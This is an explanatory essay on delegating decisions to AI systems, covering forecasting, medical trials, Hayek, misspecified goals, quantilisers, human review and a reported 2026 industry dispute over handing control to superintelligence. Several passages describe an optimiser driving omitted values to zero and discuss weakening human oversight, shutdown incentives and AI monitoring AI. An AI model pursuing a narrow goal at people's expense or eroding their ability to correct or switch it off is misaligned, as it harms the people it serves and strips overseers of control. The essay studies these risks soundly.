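A narrower version of the argument still holds. Each tournament question lists its possible answers or gives a numerical scale, and the answer to most is known within months. The question writers have therefore turned part of a large world into a small one before any bot sees it. The tournaments don't test whether an AI system would think of an outcome that nobody had listed.

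Both people and machines can also miss a large change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly when the past is a poor guide.

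### From forecasting to choosing

A good forecaster isn't necessarily a good decision-maker. Ana needs a forecast of what will happen if she joins the firm and another for the start-up, and she will find out only whether the forecast for the job she takes was right. Astral Codex Ten calls these conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

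Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters tend to vote out a government when the economy is already failing. A forecaster could then be right that a bad economy is more likely next year if the opposition wins, even if the opposition would do no harm. Voters want to know what their choice would cause. To test causal forecasts, the Institute is using a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on, so they can see both futures, which nobody can do for Ana.

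Trials of AI-assisted decisions have had mixed results. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 92 doctors worked through treatment decisions. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual resources, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Users often left out important details or did not accept a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask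 better questions.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. This gives some support to delegating decisions fully to AI rather than only taking its advice, at least for tasks where someone can score the answers.

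### Knowledge that nobody has gathered

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection to central planning also bears on delegation. Some economists thought a planning board could run an economy by working out the best use of all its resources. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek granted that finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant information, but he denied that any mind could have it.

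Much of the information is what particular people know about their own time and place. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Prices let other people benefit from such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

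The board lacks information, not the means to process it, so more computing power doesn't answer this objection. Better ways of gathering information might. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI could turn much local knowledge into data that a central decision-maker can use, making central control more efficient than it was in Hayek's day. A shipping company, for example, can already track every vessel and its load.

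Some knowledge will be harder to collect. A supplier has a reason to exaggerate its costs if it expects a planner to use them to set prices. Other facts don't exist until somebody acts. A baker finds out whether the neighbourhood wants rye bread by baking some. Ana may not know how much she would mind living in Singapore until she has spent a winter there, and no system can find a preference in her records before she has formed it.

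### Optimising part of what people want

A system that decides for people needs a description of what they want, but nobody can write a complete one. Foster observes that the goals people give AI agents are often incomplete or in conflict. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a powerful system pursues a goal that omits something people want.

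Suppose a town has 10 square kilometres of land to divide between housing and parks. The council cares about both, and we can measure how good a plan is by multiplying the two areas. But the council tells its planning system only to maximise housing. The town starts with 2 square kilometres of housing and 8 of parks.

| Housing | Parks | System's score | Value to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
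| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the system does what the council hoped, because the town was short of housing. Past the halfway point, each improvement in its score makes the town worse, and the system finishes by building on the last park. A weaker system that could find land for only 5 square kilometres of housing would have served the council better.

The system removes the parks because their land could be used to raise the score, and keeping them does not raise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that something similar happens under fairly general conditions. If the goal omits some of what people value, and everything draws on the same limited resources, then pursuing the goal far enough reduces the omitted things to their lowest possible level. There is no upper limit on how large the overall loss can be.

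They also found that people can avoid much of the loss by correcting the goal along the way. The council could let the system make small changes and ask after each one whether the town now needs more housing or more parks. This works only if the council notices a problem in time and the changes are small or easy to undo, since a park is hard to restore once it has been built on.

This undermines step 4 of the argument for delegation. A system can get closer to the maximum of the function it has while getting further from what people want, and greater computing power can make this worse. None of this refutes maximising as a standard, since a plan with no parks has low utility by the council's own values.

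### Quantilisers

One response is to have a system optimise less hard. A satisficer isn't safe enough, because it could pick a disastrous plan that meets its aspiration level. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser, which chooses at random from the best of the ordinary options.

A quantiliser needs three things: a way of scoring options, a description of how often people would choose each option if left to themselves, and a fraction q. It works in two steps:

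1. Rank the options by score, and keep the best ones until they account for a fraction q of people's ordinary choices.
2. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often people would choose it.

Suppose a haulage firm's planners are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 delivery plans, whose speed scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan gets the top score only because it leaves the drivers too little time to sleep. It would do 1,000 units of harm, which the score doesn't include.

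| Method | Average score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choose as the planners would (q = 100%) | 50 | 1 |
| Quantiliser with q = 10% | 95 | 10 |
| Quantiliser with q = 1% | 99.5 | 100 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 1,000 |

With q at 10%, the firm gets most of the available speed with a hundredth of the maximiser's expected harm. Taylor proved a general limit on expected harm. A quantiliser is never more than 1/q times as likely as people to choose any given option, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if people chose for themselves. This limit holds whatever the harm is, and the firm doesn't need to know which plan is dangerous or why.

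The bound protects against harmful plans only if people would rarely propose them. If one planner in five would already have proposed overworking the drivers, limiting the risk to ten times that level offers no useful protection. The bound also weakens over a series of separate choices. If a system makes ten choices, each from the best tenth, some sequences could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as when people were choosing. Scoring whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but is harder to do. A quantiliser will also never choose a plan that people would never propose, which rules out brilliant new plans as well as dreadful ones.

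Later researchers have applied the idea to systems that learn from rewards. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan studied rewards that are a fair guide to what people want while a system behaves normally, but become a poor guide when the system tries hard to maximise them. They proved that penalising departures from normal behaviour can guarantee a minimum level of true performance, provided the penalty measures those departures in the right way. Their penalty worked better than the usual one in simulations that included traffic control and insulin dosing.

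In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues warned about penalties for departing from normal behaviour. In practice, "normal behaviour" usually means a model's prediction of what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation the model's predictions are uncertain, so it assigns some probability to actions that no person would take, and the penalty for taking them may be small. The penalty therefore gives the least protection in situations where people have the least experience, and where simple forecasting methods and lists of possible outcomes also work poorly.

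### Judging a system that one cannot check

People with little time and information also have to decide whether to delegate. Just as Ana can't work out which job is right for her, she can't work out whether an AI system has chosen the right one. But she can treat delegation as a decision procedure and ask how well it is likely to work.

Sometimes people don't need to trust the system, because answers can be easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whatever produced it. The shortest tour of the Korean bars came with lower bounds that another program could verify. Most everyday decisions come with no such check, so people have to decide whether to trust a system based on its record, what is at stake, and whether they could reverse its choices.

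A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people might expect. If a system has made n similar decisions without a disaster, people can be 95% confident only that disasters happen in fewer than about 3/n of cases. Suppose each good decision gains 60 units and a disaster loses 4,000. Delegating is then better than doing nothing if disasters happen in less than about 1.5% of cases, and it takes about 200 decisions without a disaster to show that they do. If a disaster would lose 4 million units, it takes about 200,000 decisions without one to show that delegating is better.

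The same arithmetic makes the safety of driverless cars slow to prove. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A system cannot build up such a record on decisions that come up once in a generation.

A record, even a perfect one, is also evidence only about similar decisions. Foster contrasts an AI agent with older automatic systems such as trading programs, which follow strategies that people wrote in advance and can read. Because an agent creates its course of action as it runs, its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do with a new tool or a new goal. Someone who has let a system book hotels for a year has learned little about how it would manage a pension.

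Letting a person overrule the system is the obvious safeguard, but its value depends on the stakes. Suppose 99% of a system's plans are good, and each good plan gains 60 units. A reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the good plans and wrongly approves 10% of the bad ones. A rejected plan gains and loses nothing.

| Loss from a bad plan | Expected value without review | Expected value with review |
|---|---|---|
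| 40 | 59.0 | 53.4 |
| 4,000 | 19.4 | 49.5 |

When a bad plan does little damage, the reviewer makes things worse by rejecting good ones, much as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. But the reviewer is well worth having if a bad plan would do great damage, despite being wrong ten times as often as the system. So supervision can be useful even when the system has better judgement than its supervisor. The supervisor only has to catch enough of the bad plans, which becomes harder if the supervisor can't follow the system's reasoning.

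In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues showed that a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about what they want. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain or as people become more prone to mistakes.

If a decision is easy to reverse, people can learn from a bad result and delegate less next time. Foster points out that an agent's actions can be difficult or impossible to undo. A sensible policy would therefore start with small, reversible decisions and extend the system's authority as its record grows. This takes time that people may not have. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects people to make much of their AI policy during a series of overlapping emergencies. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he was giving his own views.

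Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School and elsewhere asked people in six countries about ten decisions, from choosing a family holiday to laying off workers. Majorities generally preferred a human to an algorithm, and a short explanation of why algorithms work well changed few minds. Some respondents may have underrated the algorithm, while others may have cared about who decides as well as what gets decided.

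### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than any person. On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to delegate becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

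That comparison is strongest for decisions that resemble driving. Driverless cars make the same kinds of choice millions of times, nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, and a city can take the cars off its roads if they do badly. In governing a country, by contrast, large decisions are rare, people disagree about what would count as success, and a government that has given up power may be unable to take it back.

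Rival executives objected to handing society as a whole over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a "handover". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that losing all control over the future in exchange for curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

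Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting anything of the kind. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But in a statement that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he distinguished AI that runs the world from AI that carries out a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He thought the second was often desirable but saw reasons to limit it, including job losses and the danger of letting AI build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He added that people may want to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, judged that the executives' positions might be closer than their rhetoric. Axios stood by its original report.

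Amodei's case against government by AI applies even if AI would govern well. He compared the idea of such government to the old claim that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or more secure. He therefore rejects step 5 of the argument for delegation, that every way of deciding should be judged by its outcomes.

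A maximiser could try to accommodate Amodei by counting the loss of self-government as a bad outcome, which would weigh against delegation, perhaps heavily. But a large enough gain in health or safety could still outweigh that loss, and Amodei's "never" implies that no gain is large enough. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to keep people in charge that would remain even if human thinking had no limits.

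OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published five days later, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A smaller gap would presumably make the systems easier to supervise, but people would lose whatever good the more capable ones could have done.

People may end up delegating more than they think wise. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told a Harvard audience that many in the industry expect AI to take over running society, and that they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". He urged the audience to reject this view.

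Competition is one reason to expect organisations to delegate more decisions to machines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks that the organisations that have done best in recent decades are those that gave most of themselves over to machines. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision may lose to one whose managers don't. The researcher Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. Mowshowitz replies that nobody knows how to keep that arrangement stable, and that the only alternative he knows of that is better than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

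Each small act of delegation can also make the next one harder to judge. A firm that lets a system do its accounts may stop training people who could spot a mistake in them. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, each decision to delegate might have looked reasonable at the time, because the system had a good record and little was at stake. But people would by then find it much harder to tell whether the systems were choosing well, or to start making the decisions themselves again.
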